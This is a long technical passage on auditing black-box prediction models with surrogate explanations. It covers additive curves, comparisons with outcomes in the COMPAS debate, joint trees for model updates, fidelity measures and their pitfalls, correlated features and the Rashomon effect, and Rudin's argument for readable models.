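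*Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) fits such curves to neural networks by minimising the average squared difference between g and the network's output. For two-class networks, it fits the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability, because effects add up more naturally on that scale.

The curves can reveal that a model's prediction moves in the wrong direction as a feature changes. For a FICO credit data set, the organisers of a competition had listed 16 features that should move the prediction steadily in one direction. The curves showed that the network's predictions followed the expected direction for 15 of them. The exception was the number of months since the applicant last opened an account, where the prediction rose when it should have fallen. Tan and colleagues then checked the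 network itself by changing that feature in every record. The prediction rose for 70% of the records, so the fault was real, but the curve did not describe the other 30%.

A curve is an average over everybody, and it fails where the original model contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the insurer's model uses only age and mileage, and gives these risk scores:

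| | Low mileage | High mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 50 | 70 |
| 25 and over | 40 | 20 |

Risk rises with mileage for young drivers and falls with mileage for older ones, perhaps because the model has learned that people who seldom drive are out of practice. If a quarter of applicants fall in each combination of age and mileage, the average score is 45. Young drivers average 60 and older ones 30, so the age curve adds 15 points for young drivers and subtracts 15 for older ones. Both mileage groups average 45, so the mileage curve is flat at zero.

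The additive surrogate therefore gives 60 to every young driver and 30 to every older driver, and is wrong by 10 points for everybody. A manager looking at the flat curve would conclude that mileage doesn't matter, although it moves every applicant's score by 20 points.

The problem is worse if the groups differ in size. Suppose only 10% of applicants are under 25, with mileage split evenly in both age groups. The best-fitting mileage effect is then 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 20 = −16. The curve shows high mileage lowering the score by 16 points, which is roughly right for older drivers but has the wrong sign for all the younger ones.

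In a simulation, Tan and colleagues added the product of two features to a function they had written, with each feature spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the curve for one of the two features did not change. On real data, an additive surrogate of a network that predicted bicycle rentals had a typical error of 0.92 against the network, while the network's error against the true counts was 0.38. The surrogate's curves could take almost any shape, so most of its error probably comes from interactions between features.

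The analyst can fix this by adding terms for pairs of features, h_jk(x_j, x_k), and drawing each one as a grid like the one above. Ten features make 45 possible pairs, which is more grids than a manager will look at, so the analyst has to choose a few and should report how much they improve the agreement.

### Comparing a risk score with what happened

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) compare the surrogate with a second readable model to judge whether the original model's behaviour is justified. They assume that the auditor cannot query the original model and has only a table of past cases with each person's details, risk score and true outcome.

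They train an additive surrogate, which they call the mimic model, on the scores, and another additive model on the true outcomes, using the same people and the same features. Then they subtract one set of curves from the other:

difference for feature j = h_j (mimic) − h_j (outcomes)

If the mimic's curve adds 0.5 for women and the outcome curve adds 0.1, the difference is 0.4, so the score overstates women's risk relative to the outcomes. Two trees would be much harder to compare this way.

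The two models must also use the same scale. For example, the Chicago police's score for the risk of involvement in a shooting had almost no relation to outcomes when the score was below 350, but a steep one above that. Tan and colleagues first transformed such scores so that they rose linearly with the log-odds of the outcome. They also trained both models many times on different samples to estimate a margin of error for each difference.

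They could check the mimic on two of their four data sets, because they already knew something about how those scores were calculated. The first used a simple published formula for the risk that a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon, with weights of 3, 1 and 1 on three features. On 126,457 stops, the mimic recovered those weights and gave every other feature zero weight. The second used the Chicago score, which the police said was based on 8 of the 16 features in the data. The mimic's curves were flat for the other 8, which included race and sex.

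The main case was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained fewer than 7,000 usable records from one Florida county. The two models agreed on the effect of previous offences, and on age between 20 and 70. They disagreed elsewhere:

- For 18- and 19-year-olds, the mimic gave a low risk, while the outcomes put the risk at its highest.
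- The mimic gave African Americans a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes supported.
- The mimic overstated the risk for women and understated it for men.

None of this shows that COMPAS takes race as an input. Tan and colleagues include race deliberately, because a score can vary with race through other features. The outcomes may also be biased by past discrimination. Only 3% of the records were for people aged 18 to 20.

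A more serious problem is that the mimic was a poor copy. Its typical error was 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better, so the simple form of the curves was not the cause. Tan and colleagues suspected missing inputs and devised a test. If the original model uses a feature that the auditor lacks, and that feature also helps to predict outcomes, then the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other data sets.

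Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that the COMPAS analysis is invalid because ProPublica's data lack most of the 137 variables COMPAS uses. If age is correlated with a questionnaire answer missing from the data, the auditor's age curve absorbs that answer's effect and may look nothing like the one in COMPAS.

They looked instead at the lowest score at each age. The people with these scores mostly had no criminal record, so if everything else in the formula can only add risk, the scores should show the effect of age alone. The lowest score fell quickly up to about age 33 and more slowly after that, although the company's documents describe a straight line. After they subtracted this effect, adding race to their best model of the remaining score reduced its error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at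 most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history.

Rudin and colleagues admit they cannot verify this, and they also lacked the answers on work, education and drug use. I would not rely on either account of race in COMPAS, but their objection to the curves is sound. An insurer's manager is better placed than these researchers because the company can refuse to buy a model unless the supplier provides the full list of inputs.

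### Comparing two versions of a model

Managers often have to approve an update to a model they already use. The supplier may report that accuracy has risen from 84% to 85%, but the update could still change thousands of decisions. The manager needs to know which applicants would get a different decision under the new version.

An analyst could extract one tree from each version and compare them. The trees will probably test different conditions in a different order, so the analyst has to match every leaf of one with every leaf of the other. In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (2023), Haldar, Saha and colleagues instead build a joint surrogate tree, in which the two surrogates share the same conditions for as long as possible.

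The algorithm runs both versions on the same records. At each node it looks for a single question that suits both, by minimising

impurity left in the old version's answers + impurity left in the new version's answers

The surrogates separate in a branch only when at most one more question would perfectly sort one surrogate's predictions there. Below that point, each surrogate has its own branches. A region of change is any area where a leaf from the old version overlaps with a leaf from the new one and their predictions differ.

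For the insurer, both surrogates might split drivers first by past claims and then by age. Among drivers under 25 with no claims, the old version rates everyone as low risk, while the new one also uses the postcode and rates city drivers as high risk. The manager gets one rule, "under 25, no claims, city postcode: was low, now high", and can object to it.

Haldar and colleagues tested the method on 26 pairs of models from 13 data sets, with trees of up to six levels. Joint trees needed 21 rules on average to describe the differences, compared with 337 for separate trees. When rules from joint trees marked a case as changed, they were right about as often as rules from separate trees. But the joint trees found fewer of the real changes, a drop of about 23% on average.

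Joint trees miss a larger share of the differing cases when the two models are close in accuracy, as a model and its update are most likely to be. Across the eight data sets that the paper reports in full, the trees found an average of 54% of the differing cases for the two models furthest apart in accuracy, but only 26% for the two closest, and 2% for one of the close pairs. The analyst should therefore also count the changed decisions directly, which doesn't require a surrogate. If 900 of 20,000 past applicants get a new rating and the rules account for 500 of them, the manager should ask about the other 400 before signing.

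In a case study on advertising, a company had adjusted a model to treat people who don't own homes more fairly, because the original model predicted too many purchases from them. The joint tree showed that the adjusted model predicted purchases from some non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34 where the original had not, so the correction had made the error worse for that group.

The manager can't use a joint tree to determine which version is right about the people the two versions treat differently. That requires true outcomes, as in *Distill-and-Compare*. Joint trees also work only for models that sort cases into classes, so an insurer with a continuous risk score would first have to decide how large a change in score counts as a difference.

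| Form | What it shows | What it misses | Reader it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The full path to each answer | Gradual effects; detail beyond a few levels | A manager following typical cases |
| Rule list | A short route to one answer | The meaning of later rules on their own | Someone checking cases from the top down |
| Rule set | Separate rules, each readable alone | Cases that fit two rules or none | A specialist checking individual rules |
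| Additive curves | The average effect of each feature | Interactions, unless the analyst adds pairs | Someone asking whether a feature pushes the right way |
| Mimic and outcome curves | Where scores and outcomes part | Effects of inputs missing from the data | An auditor with past outcomes but no query access |
| Joint surrogate tree | Groups that an update treats differently | Many small changes; which version is right | A manager approving a new version |

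## Measuring how closely a surrogate follows the model

Every surrogate leaves something out, and analysts usually summarize the loss in a single fidelity figure. A reviewer who reads "92% fidelity" in a supplier's document needs to know what the analyst counted and which cases they used, because the same surrogate can score very differently if either changes.

### Agreement rate, F1 and R²

The agreement rate is the share of cases on which the surrogate g and the original model f give the same answer:

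agreement = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) / (number of cases)

Measuring how often the surrogate and the model give the same answer suits models that sort cases into classes, but it ignores the model's confidence. Burger (2026) notes in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become a "yes" when the cut-off is 0.5. A surrogate that gives 0.51 where the model gives 0.99 therefore counts as agreeing, while one that gives 0.49 where the model gives 0.51 counts as disagreeing.

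F1 concentrates on one class, such as rejected loan applications. It combines two shares:

- precision, the share of the surrogate's rejections that the model also rejects
- recall, the share of the model's rejections that the surrogate also rejects

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The labels here are the original model's predictions. The same formula applied to true outcomes measures accuracy, so a report that gives an F1 score should state which labels the analyst used.

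For models that output a number, such as an expected cost, the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − E[(f − g)²] / Var(f)

E[(f − g)²] is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs, and Var(f) is the variance of the original model's outputs, their average squared distance from their own mean. An R² of 1 means the outputs are identical. A surrogate that gives everyone the model's average output scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

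*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses another measure, which divides each difference between the model's and the surrogate's outputs by the larger of the two. If the model predicts a 2% risk of default for an applicant and the surrogate predicts 1%, the error is 50%, but if they predict 90% and 89%, it is about 1%. For a lender with mostly safe customers, small differences between low risks would dominate the score.

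### A lender's tree with 92% agreement

Suppose a lender's model approves or rejects loan applications, and an analyst has extracted a small decision tree from it. On 10,000 new applications, the model approves 9,000, and the tree agrees with the model on 9,200, or 92%.

A rule that approves everybody agrees with the model on the 9,000 people the model approves, or 90%, but it contains no information about how the model decides. The rule disagrees with the model on 1,000 people and the tree disagrees on 800, so the tree removes only a fifth of the disagreements.

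Burger turns this comparison into a score called Target-Model Skill:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

Here r is a simple reference rule, and D is the average squared difference from the original model's output. If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, D is the share of cases where the tree or the reference rule disagrees with the model. The tree disagrees on 8% of cases and the reference rule on 10%, so the tree's skill is 1 − 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.2. R² is the same calculation with the model's average output as the reference.

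Suppose also that the tree rejects 1,000 applicants, 600 of whom the model rejects too. The table compares the tree with the rule that approves everybody.

| Measure | Tree | Approve everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 92% | 90% |
| F1 for approvals | 0.956 | 0.947 |
| F1 for rejections | 0.60 | 0 |
| Skill against approving everybody | 0.20 | 0 |
| R² (approval = 1, rejection = 0) | 0.11 | −0.11 |

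All five rows describe the same tree on the same applications. The tree looks excellent on the agreement rate and the F1 for approvals, but the empty rule looks almost as good on both. A reviewer should ask for the figure for rejections, the decisions that applicants are most likely to dispute. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes calculating fidelity separately for each class when one class is rare.

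### The same tree on different applicants

Of the 800 disagreements, 200 fall among the 500 applicants who are self-employed. The tree agrees with the model on 60% of them and on 93.7% of the other 9,500. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 93.7% = 92%

If the lender advertises to self-employed people and they grow to 30% of applicants, agreement drops to 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 93.7%, or about 84%, even though neither the model nor the tree has changed.

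Even 60% agreement may overstate how closely the tree follows the model. If the model approves 70% of self-employed applicants, a rule that approves everybody agrees with the model on 70% of them. The tree's skill in this group is then 1 − 0.40 / 0.30, or −0.33, so a reviewer would do better to ignore the tree there.

F1 also varies with the mix of applicants. Suppose the tree still catches 60% of the model's rejections and wrongly rejects 4.4% of the applicants the model approves, but the model now rejects 5% of applicants instead of 10%. A larger share of the tree's rejections are then mistakes, and its F1 for rejections falls from 0.60 to 0.49.

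R² depends on how widely the model's outputs vary. Suppose a risk score has a standard deviation of 20 points across all applicants, and the surrogate's typical error is 5 points (a mean squared error of 25). R² is then 1 − 25 / 400 = 0.94. In a group where the scores have a standard deviation of only 6 points, the same typical error gives 1 − 25 / 36 = 0.31. A low R² for a group can therefore mean either that the surrogate does badly there or that the model gives everyone in the group similar scores. Reporting the typical error in points alongside R² lets a reviewer distinguish the two cases.

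An average can also hide large errors near the cases that matter most. Burger trained a neural network to separate two classes of points, picked 50 places where the network was almost undecided, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The average squared difference between the surrogates' and the network's probabilities was 0.054 over all the test points but 0.109 near the chosen places. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the overall average. The surrogates' skill relative to a constant prediction was 0.74 overall and 0.26 near the chosen places.

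Test cases that an analyst invents may also be unrealistic. When Burger added random noise to five numerical features of American census records, about 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. A surrogate's agreement rate on such records would be a poor guide to its agreement rate on real applicants.

### Gaps between groups in real data

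The lender's self-employed applicants are invented, but in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for similar gaps in four real data sets. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions as original models, fitted a small tree and an additive surrogate to each, and compared the surrogates' fidelity across groups defined by sex or race.

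The largest gap was in data on 20,427 law students, where the neural network predicted who would pass the bar exam. For the worst-served racial group, the additive surrogate's agreement with the network was 13.5 percentage points below its average, and the tree's was 11.5 points below. In the other three data sets, which covered income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, the worst-served group was never more than 1.5 points below the average. A reviewer therefore can't assume that every surrogate has a large gap.

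Gaps arise easily because a program that minimises total disagreement can usually reduce it most by choosing questions that suit large groups. *Context-Adaptive Inference* adds that when several groups are about equally large, a single fit may describe an average that matches none of them. In the experiments, though, the worst-served group wasn't always the smallest. Balagopalan and colleagues also trained the tree on equal numbers of cases from each group, but this did not reliably close the gaps and sometimes widened them.

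They also prove a result about approval rates that helps to show what a surrogate is good for. Call the average of g(x) − f(x) within a group its mean error. Then, for any two groups,

(approval gap in the surrogate) − (approval gap in the model) = (mean error in group 1) − (mean error in group 2)

The mean error averages errors with their signs, so opposite mistakes cancel. Suppose the lender's tree and model disagree on 200 self-employed applicants, and the tree approves 100 people the model rejects and rejects 100 the model approves. The tree's mean error is zero, and it approves 70% of the group, the same as the model. A manager could rely on the tree for the group's approval rate, but not for individual decisions, because it disagrees with the model on two in every five applicants in the group.

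*ReasonX* gives each leaf of a surrogate tree its own estimated agreement rate, as Di Castro and Bertini's table does for each rule. A manager who traces a self-employed applicant's path down the tree might then see 60% agreement at the leaf, even though the overall rate on the cover page is 92%.

Agreement rates measured on fewer cases are less certain. With 10,000 test cases, an agreement rate of 92% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. A rate of 60% has a margin of about 4 points with 500 cases and 21 points with 20 cases, which is how many a small leaf might have. An analyst who can query the model can narrow the margin by generating additional realistic applicants of the same kind.

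### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

A bigger tree could raise the lender's 92% fidelity, and so could covering fewer applicants. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between the surrogate's complexity, fidelity and coverage. An analyst might fix the coverage and look for the most faithful formula with at most five features, or require 95% fidelity and see how much more complex the surrogate becomes as it covers more applicants.

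In one illustration by Poyiadzi and colleagues, a tree with seven leaves agreed with a black box on 92% of a grid of points. They argue that on a suitable smaller region, a tree of the same size could do as well or better, or a simpler tree could reach the same 92%. They tested this by fitting surrogates inside circles of different sizes around a single case. Fidelity generally rose as the circles shrank. On a set of diabetes data, the surrogates in smaller regions also needed fewer features.

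The explanation also changed. In an experiment with two features, one feature's weight was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. Someone who read only the surrogate for the largest circle would have thought that raising this feature made one class more likely, when near the chosen case it made that class less likely.

These are small demonstrations, and a narrower region isn't always easier to describe. If the lender's analyst fits a new tree of the same size to self-employed applicants alone, the best such tree must agree with the model on at least 60% of them, because the old tree already does. But it might not reach 92%, since the model may treat self-employed people in a complicated way. The new tree would also cover only 5% of applicants.

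A small gain in fidelity can require many more terms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to describe 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke, which it could only query. Its surrogates reached an average R² of 0.976 and had a median of 128 terms. A human analyst's surrogate reached 0.959 with 42 terms. The extra terms captured about two-fifths of the variation that the shorter formula had missed. Even the 42-term formula is long for a manager, and Liu and Yang accept that no clinician could read the longer one at a glance.

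### Models that no small tree can follow

Sometimes an analyst can't find a small tree with high fidelity because none exists. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that many models are too complex for a tree of manageable size to approximate well.

Parity is the standard example. Suppose an application form has ten yes-or-no questions, and the model rejects an applicant if the number of "yes" answers is odd. Changing any one answer then reverses the decision.

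If a path in the tree includes nine of the ten questions, two possible forms reach its leaf, one with an odd number of "yes" answers and one with an even number. The leaf gives both the same prediction, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. Any leaf whose path omits a question is likewise right for only half of its possible forms, because half are odd and half are even. A leaf can be more than 50% accurate only if its path includes all ten questions, and then it covers a single form.

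Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness*, prove the resulting limit. With n yes-or-no questions there are 2ⁿ possible forms, and a tree with L leaves can match parity on at most

(2ⁿ + L) / 2

of them. For ten questions and 16 leaves, that is 520 of 1,024 forms, or 50.8%. To reach 92%, the tree would need at least 861 leaves. With twenty questions, even 1,000 leaves can't get above 50.05%.

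The limit assumes that every form is equally common. If nearly all real applicants give one of a few dozen combinations of answers, a small tree might follow the model well for those applicants. Few real models behave like parity on ten features, but the interaction between age and mileage in the insurer's model is plausibly a milder example.

When parity depends on only two questions, a tree with four leaves matches it exactly, but a greedy program may not find that tree. Half of all forms are odd before the first split, and half are odd on each side of it, so the Gini gain is zero whichever question comes first. A program that requires a gain will stop there, and one that doesn't may split first on irrelevant features. An analyst who gets a low fidelity figure should therefore try a better search before attributing the figure to the model.

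A model can be easy to explain even when no small tree reproduces it. For example, "Reject if the number of yes answers is odd" completely describes parity, and a manager can understand it immediately. Lyu and colleagues show that a chain of trees, in which each tree receives the previous one's answer as an extra input, can also compute parity compactly. For twenty questions, the chain has size at most 400 by their measure, while a single tree needs at least 524,288 even if it is allowed to be wrong a quarter of the time. Low fidelity may therefore just mean that the analyst chose the wrong form of surrogate.

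### High fidelity and poor accuracy

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured how accurate a surrogate is when it follows a network closely. For each data set, Eshbaugh trained a neural network and a linear model on the true values, and a linear surrogate on the network's outputs. Both linear models are weighted sums of the features.

The first data set was artificial, with true values that followed the curve x × sin(x) for x between −4 and 4, plus some noise. The curve is symmetrical around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and predicts no better than the average. The second data set recorded people's medical insurance costs. All the figures are R².

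| Data | Surrogate against network | Network against truth | Plain linear model against truth | Surrogate against truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

On the artificial data, the surrogate's fidelity was practically zero even though the network was almost perfect. So low fidelity is not evidence that the original model is bad.

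On the insurance data, the surrogate explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in real costs. A manager who mistook the 92% for accuracy in predicting costs, and used the surrogate to budget for next year's claims, would do worse than with the plain linear model.

Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage to parts of its behaviour that a linear formula can't capture. This explains why the surrogate was less accurate than the network, but not why it was less accurate than the plain linear model, which can't capture those parts either. The surrogate must also have copied some of the network's errors.

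The size of the gap is surprising, however. If both formulas are ordinary least-squares fits and all the figures describe the same population, then a linear formula could correct errors that make up 11 of the 13 percentage points of variation the network fails to explain. That would raise the network from 0.87 to about 0.98, which is hard to believe. Eshbaugh gives no margin of error for these figures, so the 0.67 deserves some caution, but the difference between fidelity and accuracy doesn't depend on it.

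The third experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models only on the middle 80% of the data by income, then tested them on the lowest and highest tenths as well. The errors below are typical distances from the true price.

| Income group | Surrogate's R² against network | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
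| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the low-income tail, fidelity fell to 0.289. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly non-linear there. That may be right, but R² also falls when a model's outputs vary less, and predicted prices in poor areas may well be similar. The paper doesn't report how widely they vary. Either way, the linear formula gives someone who must approve the network little help in understanding why one home in a poor area gets a higher prediction than another.

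The risk of treating fidelity as accuracy is clearer in the high-income tail. Fidelity there was about the same as in the middle group, but the surrogate was now closer to the true prices than the network was. The network had learned nothing about such expensive areas, and its predictions had become much worse. A reviewer who checked only fidelity would have missed this drop in the network's accuracy.

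### Is there a good threshold?

There is no good general pass mark for how closely a surrogate should follow the model because, as Burger argues, the acceptable error depends on what people use the explanation for and what happens if it is wrong. Liu and Yang set a minimum average R² of 0.95 before they ran any tests. That stopped them from lowering the threshold afterwards, but they don't explain why they chose 0.95 rather than 0.90 or 0.99.

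Their data suggest that a surrogate with an R² of 0.95 can still miss serious flaws in a model. They planted flaws in 24 of the 32 models. In one kind of flaw, the model underestimated the risk for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients, by enough to turn a 50% risk into 27%. The human analyst's surrogate mostly adds up separate effects and has only two interactions, so it can't describe most such subgroups. Yet its R² against the logistic regressions, including the flawed copies, never fell below 0.968.

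A fixed threshold for agreement can also mislead. If a lender's model approves 97% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 97% of the time and passes a 95% threshold.

A threshold is easier to defend when it comes from a particular use. Suppose the manager would object to the lender's model if it approved self-employed applicants at a rate more than 10 points below everyone else's. The tree shows a gap of about 21 points. By Balagopalan and colleagues' result, the tree's mean errors in the two groups would have to differ by more than 11 points to overturn that finding, and the analyst can check whether they do. (For this question, the analyst could also skip the tree and count the model's own approvals.)

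Suppose the lender wants to use the tree to write letters telling rejected applicants why the model turned them down. For this purpose 92% is far too low, because the tree would approve 400 of the 1,000 people whom the model rejects, and so contains no reason for their rejection.

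## Why a surrogate that matches closely can still mislead

Two models can reach the same answers in different ways, so a surrogate can match the original model on every available case and still misrepresent how that model works.

### When two features always move together

Suppose the insurer's original model uses only the applicant's postcode, rating those with a city postcode as high risk and everyone else as low risk. Of 20,000 past applicants, 8,000 live in the city and 12,000 in the countryside. All the city applicants park on the street, and all the others have a garage.

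An analyst now trains a tree on the model's ratings. The questions "City postcode?" and "Parks on the street?" divide the applicants into the same two groups, so their Gini gains are equal. The program breaks the tie arbitrarily and picks parking, perhaps because that column comes first in the file.

| | Parks on the street | Has a garage |
|---|---|---|
| City | 8,000 applicants: model high, tree high | No applicants: model high, tree low |
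| Country | No applicants: model low, tree high | 12,000 applicants: model low, tree low |

The tree agrees with the model on all 20,000 applicants, but it would mislead the manager. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity or income, so the manager might refuse to approve a model that relies on it. But few people would object to a model that relies on where a car is parked, since cars parked on the street are easier to hit or steal.

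The following year, a developer opens city flats with underground garages, and 2,000 of the next 20,000 applicants live there. The original model rates them all as high risk, and the tree rates them all as low risk. Overall agreement falls from 100% to 90%, and agreement for the new residents is zero.

The manager could not have discovered the disagreement from any fidelity figure, because the two cells of the table where the models disagree held no applicants and so did not affect the figure. Testing on new applications, or on more of them, would not have helped, because they would have followed the same pattern.

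Real features rarely match this perfectly. If 1% of applicants had fallen in the two empty cells, the parking tree would have scored 99% and a postcode tree 100%. Comparing the scores would favour the postcode tree, which is the right one, but an analyst who built only the parking tree would see a score of 99%, which looks excellent on its own.

A surrogate that substitutes a correlated feature can also lead a reviewer to wrongly accuse the model of using that feature. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both features are correlated with race, so a surrogate could match the model well with a rule based on race, even if the model never receives data on race. Rudin argues that ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS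 when it fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too.

Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The parking tree is correct as a summary, because the model did give high ratings to the people who parked on the street.

### Many surrogates with the same fidelity

If two features are interchangeable, a tree can use either one and be equally faithful to the model. A tree that uses one feature from each of three such pairs has 2³ = 8 equally faithful versions, and with ten pairs there are 1,024.

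Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose loss is within a relative tolerance ε of the best observed loss. For a surrogate, the loss is its disagreement with the original model. If the best eight-leaf tree disagrees on 5% of applicants and ε is 0.1, the set contains every eight-leaf tree that disagrees on at most 5.5%.

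Most research on the effect concerns models trained on true outcomes. *VAR* (2025) attributes it to noise and limited data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns that an explanation of any one good model reflects only one of many possible accounts of the data.

An analyst with query access can use the model to label extra applicants, but these help only if some of them separate the two features. A method that generates realistic applicants will keep city postcodes and street parking together. TREPAN draws each feature separately, which can produce impossible applicants but would also produce city residents with garages. Querying the model on those residents would reveal that it rates them as high risk.

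In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Andrés Páez attributes the variety of surrogates to the lack of a known ground truth. That seems too strong when the analyst can query the model, because they can, for example, change a postcode and see whether the output changes.

### What a reviewer can infer from a missing feature

If a faithful tree omits postcode, the manager can infer that the other features are enough to reproduce the model's ratings for these applicants, but the model may still use postcode. For example, in the student-grades experiment by Bastani and colleagues, gender still affected the predictions of forests whose surrogate trees left it out.

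The manager can say more about a feature that no other feature can stand in for. Suppose half the applicants are women, sex is unrelated to everything else on the form, and a tree without sex agrees with the model on 94% of applicants. Let q be the share of applicants whose rating would change if only their sex changed. For these people, the model gives different ratings to a man and an otherwise identical woman, while the tree gives both the same rating, so it is wrong about half of them. The total disagreement must be at least q/2, which gives

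q ≤ 2 × (1 − fidelity) = 2 × 0.06 = 12%

Even in this favourable case, sex could decide the rating of up to 12% of applicants. If other features are correlated with sex, the 12% limit no longer holds. In the parking example, changing the postcode would change every applicant's rating, yet a tree that didn't use postcode still had 100% fidelity.

The supplier's list of inputs is better evidence than the surrogate that the model doesn't use a feature. If postcode is not on the list, the model can't use it directly, although other features may provide much of the same information.

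### How to check which feature the model uses

The most direct check is to test the original model, without a surrogate. The analyst takes 1,000 real applicants, switches each one's postcode between city and country, leaves everything else the same, and runs them through the model again. In the example, this changes all 1,000 ratings, while switching parking instead changes none. With zero changes in 1,000, the analyst can be 95% confident that switching parking would affect fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar applicants.

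Changing one feature at a time can still miss features the model relies on. Suppose the model gives a high rating to anyone who has a city postcode or parks on the street. For a city resident who parks on the street, changing either feature alone leaves the rating high, so both appear irrelevant, even though changing both lowers it. The analyst should therefore change correlated features together as well as separately.

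The altered applicants should also be plausible, like a city resident with a garage. If the supplier provides only a log of past decisions, the analyst can't test altered applicants and has to look for real ones who break the usual pattern. If 200 of the 20,000 applicants do, their records are the most informative in the log.

Another check is to fit several surrogates, but repeating the fit on new samples may not help. A program that settles ties by column order will choose parking every time, so the tree will look stable. It is better to fit one surrogate without postcode and another without parking. If both match the model equally well, the data can't distinguish between the two features, and the manager should ask for the query test. If agreement falls from 94% to 85% without postcode, the program found no adequate substitute for it, which is fairly good evidence that the model uses postcode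 or something close to it.

When several summaries fit a model equally well, whoever chooses among them can influence the reviewer's verdict, and the model's owner usually wants approval. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) describes a small study of law students in which the share who trusted the same model ranged from about 9% to 88%, depending on what they saw. In a follow-up that allowed exploration, only one of six people trusted it.

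The manager should therefore choose how the summary is organised. Before seeing any results, the manager can list the features that would matter to the decision, such as postcode, age and sex, and ask for a summary arranged around them. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* describes two-level rule sets that allow this. The manager should also ask how many surrogates the analyst fitted and why the analyst chose this one for the report.

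### Rudin's case for readable models

The insurer would need none of this checking if it could read the model itself. Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models from the start for high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice and healthcare.

If a surrogate matched the original model everywhere, the organisation could use the surrogate and discard the original. Any other surrogate is wrong in some cases. Rudin says that when a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the black box either.

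That last step needs more support, because an analyst can run both models on any particular case and see whether they agree. But the parking tree shows that models can agree for different reasons, and Rudin's argument is much harder to answer on this point. A readable model trained on true outcomes might also pick parking over postcode by chance, but it would then really rate people by parking, and would continue to do so after the new flats opened. Its predictions might get worse, but the manager would still correctly understand how it made them.

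Rudin adds several practical points. A judge who uses COMPAS has to combine its score with other information, and may not know that the score ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which a readable model would show. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). When something goes wrong, an organisation with a black box and a surrogate has two models to troubleshoot.

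These problems matter more if readable models can predict well, and Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. One of her examples is a three-rule list that the program CORELS learned from Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone can see that the list uses sex, and can object to that without wondering whether sex is standing in for something else.

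Rudin also cites the Rashomon effect to support readable models. If the data allow many models that predict about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. Rudin offers this as a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields, not as a proof that one exists for every problem.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

However, the black box may be more accurate. The broadest recent evidence comes from a public leaderboard for predictions from tables of data, which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 data sets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means an expected win on about 91% of data sets. An untuned random forest has a rating of 1,000.

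The main readable contender is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that includes some pairs of features. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. The last column below gives each method's average gap to the best method on each data set, as a percentage of error.

| Method | Readable? | Elo | Gap to best |
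|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained model | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost, an ensemble of trees | No | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
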